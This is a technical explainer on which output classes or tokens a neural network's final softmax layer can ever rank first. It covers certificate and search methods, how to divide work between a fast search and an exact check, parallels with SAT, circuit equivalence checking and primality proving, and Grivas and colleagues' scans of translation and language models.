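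Avis and Jordan note that Clarkson's description assumes a single winner in step 3. If several classes tie, the program may pick one that lies on an edge between two corners and wrongly record it as reachable. Moving x slightly usually breaks the tie, but identical classes stay tied everywhere. The program would then record one as reachable and the other as unreachable, although neither can win alone. Removing duplicates at the start, as Avis and Jordan do with repeated inequalities, avoids this error if the program also records the identical classes as unreachable.

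### Searching for the certificate directly

Other methods look for the weights λ_i themselves. In a model without biases, they look for the point in the hull of the other weight vectors nearest to w_t. If the distance is zero, the λ_i that produce that point are a certificate. If not, the direction from that point to w_t is a witness.

The Frank–Wolfe method approaches the nearest point step by step. It starts with a point p in the hull, for example the nearest of the other weight vectors. At each step, it computes all the logits at the feature vector w_t − p. If t has the highest logit, this feature vector is a witness. Otherwise, the method moves p straight towards the weight vector of the class with the highest logit, stopping where p is closest to w_t. Each step takes about as much computation as a step of Braid Reflect.

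For T, the method starts at D and takes one step towards A. w_T − p is then about (0.12, 0.58), and T wins. For D, the method starts at T, which is 0.71 from D, and the first three steps reduce the distance to 0.41, 0.36 and 0.32. The distance keeps shrinking but need not reach zero in finitely many steps.

*First-order methods for the convex hull membership problem* (Filippozzi, Gonçalves and Santos, 2021) connects this method to the Triangle Algorithm. At each step, that algorithm looks for another weight vector at least as close to w_t as to p. If there is none, the plane halfway between p and w_t separates w_t from all the others, which proves t reachable. Frank–Wolfe with this stopping rule is a greedy version of the Triangle Algorithm.

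If w_t lies outside the hull at distance Δ, the Triangle Algorithm proves it within 48R²/Δ² steps, where R is again the largest distance from w_t to another weight vector. This is 48 times the perceptron's limit, because Δ equals the margin m in that limit. If w_t lies inside the hull, the algorithm gets within εR of w_t in at most 48/ε² steps, or 480,000 for ε = 0.01, and then returns "inside". It can also return "inside" for a point just outside the hull, so only an "outside" result is a proof.

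Even with approximate weights, t's lead can't exceed 100 times the sum of the absolute misses, by the argument for the box. If that sum is small, t never wins by much, though it might still win.

Biases complicate the method. 苏剑林 (2022), in *Does Your Language Model Have "Unpredictable Words"?*, limits the length of the feature vector to some ρ instead of using a box. In the notation used here, t is reachable if and only if

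ρ‖w_t − Σλ_i w_i‖ + (b_t − Σλ_i b_i)

stays above zero for every choice of weights. The post then drops the bias term, on the grounds that it hardly matters when ρ is large, and suggests Frank–Wolfe for what remains. This is safe for a class outside the hull, whose first term grows with ρ. For a class inside the hull, some weights make the first term zero and the biases alone decide. The simplified test would wrongly call D unreachable even with a bias of 0.1.

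Wolfe's minimum-norm-point method, from 1974, finds the nearest point exactly. It keeps a small set of weight vectors and repeatedly computes the nearest point in the flat space that passes through them. It then moves towards that point, adding and removing vectors. In ideal arithmetic, it finishes after finitely many steps and proves whether the classifier can output the class.

Wolfe's method is not guaranteed to finish quickly. *Wolfe's Minimum-Norm-Point Method Generalizes the Simplex Method* (2026) shows how to turn any linear programme into a nearest-point problem of similar size, on which the method's steps match those of the simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear programmes. A rule for adding vectors that made Wolfe's method provably fast would therefore do the same for the simplex method, which would be a breakthrough.

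### Solvers on graphics processors

Graphics processors are good at multiplying large matrices by vectors, which is how a language model computes its logits. Some linear-programme solvers consist almost entirely of such multiplications. They keep a candidate x and a candidate set of weights and improve each in turn, without the square matrix that makes interior-point steps require so much computation. Each step is quick, but there may be thousands of them. The solver stops when both candidates are accurate to within a set tolerance.

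The result is an approximation, but a program can often turn it into a proof. It can test x by computing the logits once. If t doesn't win there, the program can make the weights non-negative, rescale them to add up to 1 and put them into the inequality for the box. In a layer with biases, the inequality may hold by a margin despite the small errors in the weights, which proves that t is unreachable inside the box.

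A layer without biases has no such tolerance for error, because the left-hand side of the inequality is zero and any error breaks it. The approximate weights still indicate which few thousand classes belong in the certificate. Solving for the weights of those classes in exact arithmetic gives a proof if no weight is negative.

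## How should work be divided between search and exact check?

Grivas and colleagues run the exact check only on the classes that their search leaves undecided. In principle, this gives the same answers as running the check on every class.

### Why the combination is exact

If the search reports a class t as reachable, it has found a witness, so the report is right. Otherwise t goes to the exact check, which we assume is right about every class, so the final answer is right in both cases.

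The proof holds however often the search fails, as long as every undecided class goes to the exact check. A search that always failed would waste time but cause no errors. In an English–German translation model, the search by Grivas and colleagues left 184 tokens undecided, and in a Chinese–English model it left 366. The exact check found all 550 reachable, so neither model has any unreachable tokens. Counting undecided tokens as unreachable would have produced 550 errors.

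The search and the exact check must also allow the same feature vectors. Suppose T has a bias of −70, as in an earlier example, and the search accepts any feature vector while the exact check allows only features between −100 and 100. The search stops after five reflections at about (27, 172), where T wins, and reports T as reachable, but the exact check would find T unreachable. Grivas and colleagues avoid this conflict by accepting only witnesses inside the box.

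The search can safely apply a stricter test than the exact check, but not a looser one. For example, a witness with all features between −50 and 50 is still valid if the exact check allows a larger box. If the exact check requires class t to win outright, the search can't accept a tie. If the search uses rounded weights to save time, the program should recompute the logits with the original weights before it accepts a witness.

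The exact check may also run out of time or memory, in which case the program should report the class as undecided.

### The cost of one class

Let c be the cost of one search step and C the cost of one exact check. The expected cost per class is

c · (average number of steps taken) + C · (share of classes left undecided)

A larger budget raises the first term and lowers the second. To find the best balance, consider the classes that are still undecided after some number of steps. One more step costs c for each of them. If a share h of them succeed at that step, each success saves an exact check, so the average saving is hC. The extra step is worthwhile if

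h > c/C

The search should continue while the chance of success at the next step exceeds the compute needed for a step divided by the compute needed for an exact check.

This rule works well if h keeps falling, as it usually does, because the search finds the easy classes early and never finds the unreachable ones. It can fail when success comes late but predictably. The third class of the flat triangle needs about 5,900 reflections, so its chance of success is zero at every step until the last. The rule would end the search at once, even if 5,900 steps took less computation than one exact check. A more general rule is to continue if, for some m, the chance of success within the next m steps, multiplied by C, exceeds the expected computation for those steps.

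A program can estimate h by moving all the undecided classes forward together and counting successes. Suppose an exact check takes as much compute as 3,000 search steps, and 100 classes are undecided. Search and exact checks break even when, on average, one class succeeds for every 30 steps each class takes. If successes become rarer than that, the exact check is the better choice.

### A rule that needs no estimate

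A simpler rule is to spend at most C on the search for each class and then run the exact check. This never takes more than twice the compute of the best choice for that class, even one made with hindsight.

If the search would succeed using less than C compute, the rule lets it finish, which is also the best choice. Otherwise, the best choice is to run the exact check immediately, which uses C, while the rule uses 2C. The rule therefore uses at most twice as much compute as the best choice for each class, so the same limit holds for the whole layer.

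This is the ski-rental problem, in which a skier who doesn't know how many days the season will last must decide when to stop renting skis and buy a pair. Apart from rounding to whole steps, no fixed budget guarantees a better factor than two, because a budget below C may stop the search just before it would have succeeded, and one above C wastes more than C on an unreachable class. Choosing the budget at random from a suitable distribution lowers the guaranteed factor to about 1.58 on average.

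### An example with 100,352 classes

For a realistic size, the example below uses the output layer of Olmo 3 8B Instruct, for which Finlayson and colleagues timed a related linear programme. Most of the other numbers are assumptions.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Classes and features | 100,352 and 4,096 | The model |
| Time for one exact check | 2.5 minutes | Assumed from the related timing |
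| Classes left undecided | 100 | Assumed |
| Average steps for the other classes | 1.2 | Assumed from earlier language models |
| Budget | 2,500 steps | As in Grivas and colleagues |
| Time for one step on an ordinary processor | 0.05 seconds | Assumed |
| Speed of a graphics processor | 10^14 operations per second | Assumed |

Exact checks alone would take 250,880 minutes, or about 174 days, if they ran one after another. Checking only the 100 leftovers takes a little over four hours.

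On the ordinary processor, the search averages 3.7 steps, or 0.18 seconds, per class. The exact checks add an average of 0.15 seconds per class across the whole layer. The total is about 0.33 seconds per class, compared with 150 seconds for an exact check, and the whole layer takes 9.3 hours. The 100 classes the search leaves unresolved account for two-thirds of all search steps because each uses the whole budget. One exact check takes as long as 3,000 steps here, so the simple rule would set a budget of 3,000, close to the 2,500 that Grivas and colleagues used.

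A graphics processor can make the search much faster by handling many classes at once. The search for each class starts at that class's weight vector, so multiplying W by its transpose gives every logit at every starting point. This product takes about 8 × 10^13 multiplications and additions, which is less than a second at the assumed speed. It would have 10 billion entries in full, but the program can compute it in blocks and keep only the class with the largest logit at each starting point.

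Running another 2,500 steps on the 100 remaining classes takes about 2 × 10^14 operations, only two and a half times as many as the first product. Processing them together helps because the processor must read all 411 million weights at every step, whether for one class or a hundred.

Nearly all the remaining time then goes into the exact checks, so the total depends on how many classes the search leaves to check. Each additional 1,000 classes would add about 42 hours. If the two stages run on different machines, c and C should be measured in money instead of seconds, since an hour on one machine may cost far more than an hour on the other.

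### Local search for logical formulas

Researchers in logic, circuit design and number theory divided work this way long before anyone applied the idea to output layers. In logic, the satisfiability problem (SAT) is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a formula true. The formula is usually a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of several variables to have a stated value. A choice of values that satisfies every clause is called a witness.

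*Incomplete Algorithms* (Kautz, Sabharwal and Selman, 2008) describes search methods that return either a witness or "fail", never "unsatisfiable". Like Braid Reflect, one of these methods, Walksat, repeatedly picks a violated condition and repairs it. It starts with random values, picks a violated clause at random and flips one of that clause's variables. If some flip would break no other clause, Walksat makes that flip. Otherwise, it flips either a random variable in the clause or the one whose flip breaks the fewest other clauses. After a set number of flips it starts again with new random values, and after a set number of starts it returns "fail".

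A complete solver can also prove that no witness exists. It sets variables one at a time, and when it meets a contradiction, it records the cause as a new clause and backtracks. In *Deep Cooperation of CDCL and Local Search for SAT*, Cai and Zhang added local search to such solvers. For example, when a solver has set more than 40% of the variables without a contradiction, it fills in the rest and starts a local search from that assignment. If the local search fails within its budget, the solver resumes where it left off, so it can still settle every formula in principle.

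Even a failed local search can help the complete solver. After a restart, the solver usually begins with values from one of the local searches. It also gives priority to variables that often appeared in violated clauses. With these changes, the solver Glucose solved 221 of the 400 formulas in a 2020 competition, up from 159. It solved 134 satisfiable formulas, up from 68, but slightly fewer unsatisfiable ones, 87 instead of 91. An unsatisfiable formula has no witness, so looking for one takes time away from the proof. In an output layer, searching for a witness for an unreachable class likewise takes time away from proving that the class is unreachable.

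Glucose solved 37 of the 2020 formulas that neither the original solver nor the local search could solve alone, so running the two separately would not have solved these. For an output layer, the closest equivalent is to start the linear programme with the rivals that won during the failed search.

### Simulation and proof for circuits

Engineers who rewrite a circuit to make it smaller or faster need to know that the new version computes the same results. Checking tools break this problem into smaller ones by asking whether two signals inside the circuits agree on every input. The tool first runs the circuits on random inputs, which is fast, and a single input on which two signals differ proves them different. For pairs that never differ in simulation, a SAT solver searches for an input on which they do, and either finds one or proves that none exists. The tool then merges signals it has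 proved equal, which simplifies later checks.

Simulation usually takes a small part of the running time. In the early tool described in *FRAIGs* (Mishchenko, Jiang and colleagues), simulating about 4,000 random inputs took less than 5% of the running time, and the SAT solver took most of the rest. In *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), about a million rounds of simulation on an industrial arithmetic circuit took under 0.1 seconds and left 113 candidate pairs, or 48 after removing pairs with repeated structure.

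The SAT solver could not settle ten of the 48 within an hour each. A different exact method, based on probabilities, settled all ten, taking between 3 seconds and just over 2 minutes for each. But that method ran out of time on 16 pairs that the SAT solver settled in under a hundredth of a second. The exact-check time C can therefore depend heavily on the method, and trying a second exact method may save more time than adjusting the search budget.

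Results from the exact check can also guide the fast search. When the SAT solver finds an input that separates one pair of signals, the same input may separate others. In *Improvements to Combinational Equivalence Checking*, Mishchenko, Chatterjee and colleagues simulate each such input along with variants that differ from it in one bit. They keep the variants that separate further pairs, flip one more bit in each, and repeat until they find no new separations. This roughly halved the number of SAT calls that ended in a counterexample in cases where those calls had dominated the running time.

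Output layers offer the same opportunity. A feature vector that fails as a witness for t is still a witness for the class that wins there, if that class wins outright and the vector lies inside the box. In the running example, the search for D never succeeds, but it visits points where A, B and T win, which proves all three reachable. The large matrix product likewise tests each class at 100,352 points, not only at its own starting point. A program should therefore record the winner at every point that either stage computes.

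CIRCT's *FunctionalReduction.cpp*, part of an open-source compiler for hardware, sorts its results into proved, disproved and unknown, and merges only signals it has proved equal. It treats the output of any operation it can't model as if it could take any value. The compiler may miss some merges as a result, but any equality it proves still holds. Its code lists reusing counterexamples as future work. The equivalence checkers in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) also return "unknown" for circuit encodings they don't support.

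For circuits with memory, *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling* (Seufert and Scholl, 2026) uses simulation to propose equalities between signals and uses an exact method to prove the circuits equivalent. The tool discards proposals that turn out to be false. It also produces a certificate that an independent program can check, so users don't have to trust either stage.

### Quick tests and proofs for prime numbers

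In primality testing, the fast stage can prove that a number is not prime. If N is prime, then for every whole number a from 1 to N − 1, dividing a^(N − 1) by N leaves a remainder of 1. Finding an a in this range that gives any other remainder therefore proves that N is composite, though it may not reveal a factor.

The Miller–Rabin test refines this idea. For every odd composite N, at least three-quarters of the possible values of a show that it is composite, so the chance that 20 random values all fail is less than one in a trillion. *Bridging Number-Theoretic Primality Testing And Algorithmic Optimization* (2026) recommends such fast tests for routine cryptography and proofs for applications that require certainty. Treating an undecided number as prime is reasonable in routine use because the error rate has a known limit, but Braid Reflect has no such limit for an undecided class.

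Elliptic curve primality proving is a common method for the exact stage. An elliptic curve is a set of solutions, called points, to a certain kind of cubic equation, with a rule for adding two points to get a third. The order of a point is the number of copies of it that must be added to reach the curve's zero point. The method looks for a curve modulo N and a point on it whose order is a prime q larger than (N^(1/4) + 1)².

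If N were composite, it would have a prime factor p no larger than √N. The curve would then have at most (√p + 1)² points modulo p, which is no more than (N^(1/4) + 1)² and too few for a point of order q. So N is prime if q is. The method proves q prime in the same way and continues with smaller numbers until it reaches one that is easy to check, and the list of curves and points is the certificate.

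Enge (2024), in *FastECPP over MPI*, used a parallel version of the fastECPP method to prove that the number written as 86,453 ones is prime. On a single processor, the method's running time grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of digits, while a quick test's grows roughly with the square. Doubling the digits thus makes a proof take about 16 times as long, but a quick test only about four times as long. Using a quick test to rule out composites before attempting a proof therefore saves more time as the numbers get larger.

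Checking a proof takes less work than finding it. *Wright's Fourth Prime* (2017) reports a 1.5-megabyte certificate for a 4,932-digit prime. Checking the certificate for another prime of the same length took about 15 minutes.

### Running two opposite procedures together

Two one-sided procedures can together give an exact answer if one eventually proves every true "yes" and the other every true "no". A program can alternate between them and stop as soon as either finds a proof. The answer is always right because it comes with a proof, and the program always finishes because one of the two procedures must succeed. If both get equal time, the total is at most about twice what the successful procedure would need alone.

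Some one-sided procedures, like the Miller–Rabin test, are randomized. Suppose each procedure, when its answer is true, finds a proof with probability at least one half in every round. The program then needs at most two rounds on average, and the chance that it is still undecided after 20 rounds is less than one in a million. Computer scientists call this a Las Vegas algorithm because chance affects its running time but never its answer. Miller–Rabin and elliptic curve proving form such a pair in practice, although estimates of the fast elliptic curve method's running time rely on unproven assumptions.

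For an output layer without a box, Braid Reflect can prove that a class t is reachable, because it eventually finds a witness for every reachable class, ties aside. To prove that t is unreachable, a program can pause the search after 100, 200, 400 and so on reflections and solve a small linear programme containing only the rivals that have beaten t so far. If t is unreachable, those rivals are eventually enough for a certificate, as they are for D after three points.

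If the small programme has a solution instead, the code tests that solution against all the classes, as in Clarkson's method, and resumes the search if t doesn't score highest at that point.

If the interval between small linear programmes doubles each time, a search of 2,500 steps needs only five of them. There is still no useful limit on how many reflections a difficult class needs, so the full linear programme should remain as a fallback.

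## What did the two-stage procedure find in real models?

In 2022, Grivas and colleagues ran the search and the exact check on 150 public models, 7 of them language models and 143 translation models. The study took three days on a 12-core processor, or about half an hour per model.

None of the language models had unreachable tokens, but 13 of the translation models did. Across all 150 models, the search left about 2,000 tokens undecided. If every model had 30,000 tokens, a typical number for translation, that would be roughly one token in 2,000.

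### Language models

The seven language models were GPT-2 and two versions each of BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa. The search found a witness for every token, in fewer than 1.2 steps on average, so no token needed the exact check.

Only GPT-2 writes text one token at a time. The other six models fill in blanks in a sentence. Grivas and colleagues included them because people use them as classifiers, taking the most probable word for the blank as the answer, and an unreachable word could never be that answer. The study's evidence about models that write text therefore comes only from GPT-2, which was released in 2019.

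### Translation models

The translation models came from the Helsinki-NLP group, Facebook's research lab FAIR, the University of Edinburgh, and Bergamot, a project that builds models small enough to run in a web browser.

| Source | Models | Features | Bias | Most tokens left undecided in one model | Models with unreachable tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki-NLP | 32 | 512 | Yes | 115 | 13 |
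| FAIR | 4 | 1,024 | No | 184 | 0 |
| Edinburgh | 82 | 500 or 512 | Yes | 366 | 0 |
| Bergamot | 25 | 256, 512 or 1,024 | Yes | 2 | 0 |

All 13 models with unreachable tokens come from Helsinki-NLP. These models use the same weight matrix for input and output, so the output layer also has classes for source-language tokens. It hardly matters if a model that translates into English can't output a Russian token. To exclude such tokens, Grivas and colleagues chose language pairs with different scripts and counted only tokens in the target language's script. They also excluded tokens with digits or punctuation. The other 19 Helsinki models have no unreachable tokens among those counted, but may have some among the rest.

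These are the 13 models:

| Translation direction | Tokens left undecided by the search | Unreachable tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic to English | 40 | 184 |
| Russian to English | 90 | 159 |
| Bulgarian to English | 93 | 53 |
| French to Russian | 34 | 43 |
| English to Greek | 75 | 42 |
| English to Russian | 98 | 34 |
| Spanish to Greek | 67 | 32 |
| Spanish to Russian | 42 | 18 |
| Finnish to Greek | 57 | 8 |
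| German to Greek | 115 | 6 |
| Japanese to English | 109 | 2 |
| English to Arabic | 21 | 2 |
| Spanish to Arabic | 17 | 1 |

Unreachable tokens appeared in four of the five models that translate into English, four of the five into Greek, three of the seven into Russian, two of the nine into Arabic and none of the six into Hebrew.

Grivas and colleagues don't name a cause, since the models differ in too many ways. The biases and the shared weight matrix can't be the whole explanation, because the Bergamot models have both.

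Even in the Helsinki models, tokens that the search left undecided were usually reachable. In the 19 models without unreachable tokens, the search left 202 tokens undecided, and the exact check found all of them reachable. Excluding the first, second and fourth rows of the table, whose numbers are inconsistent, the remaining ten models had 694 undecided tokens, of which at most 198 were unreachable.

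### More unreachable tokens than undecided ones

In those three rows, the second number is larger than the first, although every unreachable token should be among the undecided ones.

The discrepancy may come from the box that limits each feature to between −100 and 100. When the search finds a point where a token wins, but only outside the box, the token still goes to the exact check. The program may have left such tokens out of the first count because the search found a winning point, then included them in the second count because the exact check found none inside the box.

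The published pseudocode is consistent with this explanation, since it marks a token as reachable as soon as the token wins, wherever the feature vector is. The explanation also requires biases, because the box makes no difference without them, and these models have biases.

It is also plausible that some tokens win only outside the box. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi cite earlier evidence that output weight vectors tend to crowd into a narrow cone during training, so some may be almost identical. Suppose the vectors of two tokens differ by 0.00002 in each of 512 features. Inside the box, this difference can change the gap between their logits by at most 100 × 512 × 0.00002, or about 1.02. If one token's bias is 1.1 higher, the other token can beat it only outside the box.

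If the box is the explanation, at least 144 of the 184 tokens in the Arabic–English model are unreachable only under the assumption that no feature exceeds 100 in size. The same is true of at least 69 tokens in the Russian–English model and 9 in the French–Russian model. Grivas and colleagues measured the size of real features in two other Helsinki models, but not in these three.

The two columns might instead count separate groups, with the first including only tokens that the search missed and the exact check then found reachable. The paper's plots do mark those tokens separately, but the table's caption defines the first column as all tokens for which the search failed.

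Neither the 2022 paper nor Grivas's thesis, which reprints the three rows, explains them. Repeating the exact check without the box would show which explanation is right. If the box is responsible, at least 222 tokens in the three models would become reachable. Until someone does this, the figure of 13 models depends on the box as well as the weights.

### Which tokens are unreachable

The last column of the table adds up to 584, which counts a token once for every model in which it is unreachable. Grivas and colleagues count 427 different tokens, but in the same sentence they report that 307 out of 476 are single characters, without explaining the second total. Single characters therefore make up either 72% or 64% of the unreachable tokens. Grivas's thesis repeats both totals.

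Only two of the tokens are recognisable parts of words. One is "erecti", in the Bulgarian–English model, and the other is "Предварительны", most of the Russian word for "preliminary", in the English–Russian model. The rest include the placeholder for unknown text and meaningless strings of accented letters.

Both word parts are rare because of how the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, handles unusual spellings. It produces "erecti" only for misspellings and a few rare forms, many of them from clinical texts. It produces "Предварительны" for one capitalised occurrence and for another with an unusual Unicode character. It splits other words containing these letters differently.

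A model that can't output one of these tokens can therefore still write the word using other tokens. Grivas and colleagues suggest that the alternatives could correct spelling mistakes. Judging by the kinds of tokens involved, they don't expect unreachable tokens to affect translation quality.

That reasoning is weaker for single characters, which can't be divided further. If a model can't output a character as its own token, it can produce that character only as part of a longer token. This could matter for an unusual name, although the authors describe the shorter tokens as mostly noise.

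When Grivas and colleagues sorted each vocabulary by frequency, they also found that the search generally needed more steps to prove rarer tokens reachable.

### Why some models are harder to search

The four FAIR models had no unreachable tokens, but the search left 5, 64, 173 and 184 tokens undecided. Their output layers have twice as many features as those of the Helsinki models, which should make the search easier if their weights resembled random ones.

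The number of tokens the search leaves undecided can also depend heavily on chance in training. Three of the Edinburgh models translate from Chinese to English and differ only in the random seed that set their initial weights. The search left 8 tokens undecided in one, 3 in another and 366 in the third, and all of these tokens were reachable. The next highest number among the 82 Edinburgh models was 14. A scan of one model is therefore a poor guide to how hard a retrained version will be to check.

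Bergamot's models include large "teachers" and small "students" trained by distillation, which means they learn to imitate a teacher's translations. The search decided every token in the students and left at most two undecided in each teacher. It took about one step per token for the students and more for the teachers.

Grivas and colleagues found this surprising because the students have only 256 or 512 features, while the teachers have 1,024. Part of the reason may be that students are trained on their teachers' translations, which probably contain fewer odd strings than translations collected from many sources. Nobody has tested this explanation.

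### Current language models

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a token-by-token scan of a current large language model. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (October 2026), Godey and Artzi still cite the 2022 study among the evidence that the output layer limits what real models can express.

The closest recent work is Finlayson and colleagues' test of Olmo 3 8B Instruct. They took a ranking of tokens from the base version of the model and found that the Instruct version could reproduce the first 2,480 in the same order. This proves that the top-ranked token is reachable, but it doesn't show whether the other 100,351 tokens are.

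Computing power is unlikely to be the obstacle. If a current model is as easy to search as the seven language models were, a full scan should take hours, as in the earlier example with 100,352 classes.

The older results give some reason to expect few unreachable tokens. All tokens are reachable in the smaller XLM-RoBERTa model, which has about 250,000 tokens and 768 features, or more than 300 tokens per feature. Gemma 4 E4B has only about 100 tokens per feature. But Grivas warns that future language models may have unreachable tokens, and that existing models may too after further training, because every change to the weights changes the inequalities.

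Finlayson and colleagues measured how sensitive complete rankings are to such changes. They took 100 rankings of all 50,304 tokens from a small model, Pythia 70M, and then trained the model for one more step. No weight changed by more than 0.000122, but the updated model could not produce any of the rankings exactly.

Small changes to the weights affect the top place much less than the complete ranking, since a token with a large lead at its witness can stay first through many of them. Anyone who saves the witnesses from one scan can test each on the updated weights by computing the logits once. Only the tokens whose witnesses fail would need a new search.

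### Why few features can be enough

Two papers from 2026 show why a model with far more tokens than features can still put any token first. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi prove that two features can be enough. They use no biases and place the tokens' weight vectors on a circle of radius 1, so a feature vector that points in the same direction as a token's weight vector puts that token first.

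The length of the feature vector then sets the token's probability. When the length is close to zero, each of the V tokens in the vocabulary has a probability of about 1/V. As the length grows, the chosen token's probability rises continuously towards 1. The most likely next token has a true probability of at least 1/V, so some length matches it to any desired accuracy.

The construction is impractical for a large vocabulary because neighbouring points are so close together. If Gemma's 262,144 tokens were spaced evenly around the circle, the encoder would have to produce a feature vector with a norm of about 2.7 billion to give one of them a probability of one half, which no real encoder could do.

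Basri and Jacobs (2026) show in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* that the weights don't need such careful design. They prove that even a random output layer can give accurate probabilities to the m most likely tokens, for fairly large m. Their experiments on random and trained layers support this, and they also derive an upper limit on how many probabilities any trained layer can specify.

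A rough calculation, separate from their proof, shows why many features help. Suppose the weights are random with mean zero, there are no biases, and m tokens should share the top place with a logit of L. The shortest feature vector that achieves this gives the other tokens logits with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about

L · √(m/d)

The highest of 262,144 such logits is typically about 4.6 standard deviations above zero. It stays below L if m is less than d/21, or about 120 tokens with 2,560 features. For a single token, the highest competing logit is about 9% of L.

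Language itself may also need fewer features than its vocabulary suggests. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) compares language models with the actual frequencies of the next token in a sample of contexts. The researchers also fitted an output layer with 2,560 features directly to these frequencies, choosing the feature vector for each context freely instead of computing it with an encoder. This layer matched the frequencies much more closely than even the largest models did. The fit may depend on the sample size, since 2,560 features can match any 2,560 contexts almost perfectly. It is not known whether the fit would stay as good with many more contexts.

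### Whether training finds suitable weights

None of these results guarantees that every token in a particular trained model is reachable. Godey and Artzi conclude from their proof that, in theory, a shortage of features does not affect greedy decoding. That is true of a model with suitable weights, which training may not find. The 13 Helsinki models have unreachable tokens even though they have 512 features, far more than the two in the proof.

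The theory of random weights has the same limitation, because training moves the weights away from random arrangements. Determining which classes a given model can output therefore requires checking its trained weights.

Godey and Artzi used an artificial language called SpamLang to test whether training finds good weights. Each text in SpamLang is a single randomly chosen token repeated throughout, so after the first token a model only has to keep repeating it. They proved that some set of weights can do this almost perfectly for a vocabulary of any size.

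They trained models with 576 features on vocabularies of 1,024 to 131,072 tokens. Even in the largest vocabulary, each token appeared about 300 times on average. Training became harder as the vocabulary grew, and no learning rate they tried worked properly with the largest one. Given a single token to continue, the model with a vocabulary of 16,384 repeated it correctly, while the one with 131,072 produced a jumble of different tokens.

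Their proposed explanation is that the output layer also restricts what the encoder can learn. During training, the error signal starts with one number per token and passes back through the output layer, which leaves one number per feature. In five families of real language models, including Llama 3 and Qwen3, this step reduced the signal's size by 95% to 99%.

They also trained eight language models that differed only in the width of the output layer, from 32 to 4,096 features. The widest needed 700 million tokens of text to match what the narrowest achieved with 11 billion.

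These experiments measure how well models learn, not whether their tokens are reachable. A SpamLang model might fail because its trained weights make some tokens unreachable, or because its encoder doesn't produce the feature vectors that would give reachable tokens the highest score. Running the search and the exact check on the trained output layers would distinguish these causes.

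## Does a reachable class have a real input that produces it?

A reachable class may have no real input that produces it. The search and the exact check can use any allowed feature vector, but a working network's feature vectors come from the encoder, which may never produce one that gives the class the highest score.

There are two implications to consider, and only the first is valid.

- If a class is unreachable in the output layer, no input makes the network output it. Every input enters the output layer as some feature vector, and none of them puts the class first. Grivas therefore describes the last layer as limiting the whole network. (If the proof relies on a box, the encoder must also stay inside the box.)
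- If a class is reachable in the output layer, some input makes the network output it. This doesn't follow, because the winning feature vectors may all be ones that the encoder can't produce.

Suppose the encoder in the running example ends with ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative features with zero. Class B is reachable, with (−1, 0) as a witness, but it scores higher than T only where 6·x1 + x2 is negative. That is impossible when neither feature is negative, so this network never outputs B, although its output layer could.

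Finlayson and colleagues make the same distinction for rankings, noting that the output layer may allow a ranking that the model never produces. Grivas and colleagues suspect that trained models have tokens that the output layer allows but the model never produces. Because training, like Braid Reflect, is a step-by-step search, they expect it to have trouble teaching an encoder to reach regions that Braid Reflect has trouble finding. They leave this hypothesis for future work.

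### Direction and distance

Without biases, any witness can be scaled down, so limiting the size of the features doesn't rule out any class. With biases, some classes win only at certain distances from the origin. For example, D with a bias of 0.1 wins only within about 0.4 of the origin, and T with a bias of −70 wins only at distances above 119. If an encoder's feature vectors all had lengths between 1 and 100, the classifier would never output either class.

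Biases make more outcomes possible, but they also create these bounded regions. With four classes and two features, adding a bias raises the number of possible rankings from 12 to 18, and Grivas and colleagues attribute the increase to bounded regions.

### What a final normalisation allows

Language models usually normalise the feature vector just before the output layer. The two common methods are RMS normalisation and layer normalisation.

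RMS normalisation divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, which gives it a length of √d, and then multiplies each feature by a trained number called a gain. Before this multiplication, the possible vectors form a sphere. According to *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026), they form a sphere afterwards only if all gains have the same absolute value. Otherwise they form an ellipsoid, a sphere stretched by different amounts in different directions. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) shows that the logits then lie on an ellipsoid too.

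If the output layer has no bias and every gain is nonzero, RMS normalisation doesn't change which classes are reachable. The ellipsoid surrounds the origin, so we can scale any witness to lie on its surface.

With an output bias, the fixed length can exclude classes. In the running example, with both gains equal to 1, every feature vector has length √2, or about 1.41. D with a bias of 0.1 never wins there, because its whole winning region is much closer to the origin. It would need a bias above 0.35. (Real implementations add a tiny constant to the divisor, so shorter vectors are possible, but only when the entries are almost zero before normalisation.)

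We can't check this directly with the linear programme, because linear inequalities don't describe the surface of an ellipsoid. But a winning region is convex, so the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If the region has one point inside the ellipsoid and another outside, the line between them crosses the surface at a witness that the normalisation allows. Finding the region's nearest point to the centre is a standard optimisation problem. Finding the farthest can be hard when the region is bounded, but an unbounded region always has points outside the ellipsoid.

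Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from the entries, so that they add up to zero, and rescales the vector to length √d. It then applies gains and usually adds a trained shift.

Subtracting the mean removes one dimension. With two features, gains of 1 and no shift, the only possible feature vectors are (1, −1), where A wins, and (−1, 1), where B wins. T is reachable in the output layer, but no input can produce it. Losing one dimension out of thousands should matter far less. The loss still leaves a trace in the logits, and *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains how to tell from this which of the two normalisations a model uses.

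The shift acts as a bias. If s is the shift and u is the vector before it, the logit of class i is

w_i·(u + s) = w_i·u + w_i·s

and the last term is the same for every input. A shift of (0, 4) turns the two possible vectors above into (1, 3), where T wins, and (−1, 5), where B wins, so now A is the class that no input can produce. Distance can therefore matter even when the output layer itself has no bias, as in GPT-2. The witnesses for GPT-2's tokens prove them reachable in the output layer, but rescaling a witness may not give a vector that the final normalisation can produce.

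Normalisation also limits the size of each feature, whatever the input. No entry of a vector of length √d can exceed √d, so a feature can't exceed √d times its gain, plus the size of its shift. With 2,560 features, √d is about 51. If no gain is larger than 1.9 and there is no shift, every feature vector fits in the box from −100 to 100.

### Measuring the features of real inputs

Grivas and colleagues tested their box on 10 million sentence pairs, with the models following the reference translations instead of generating their own. The features ranged from −95.4 to 94.4 in the English–Russian model and from −57.5 to 58.9 in the Bulgarian–English one. More than 99% of the extremes recorded at each output token were between −50 and 50.

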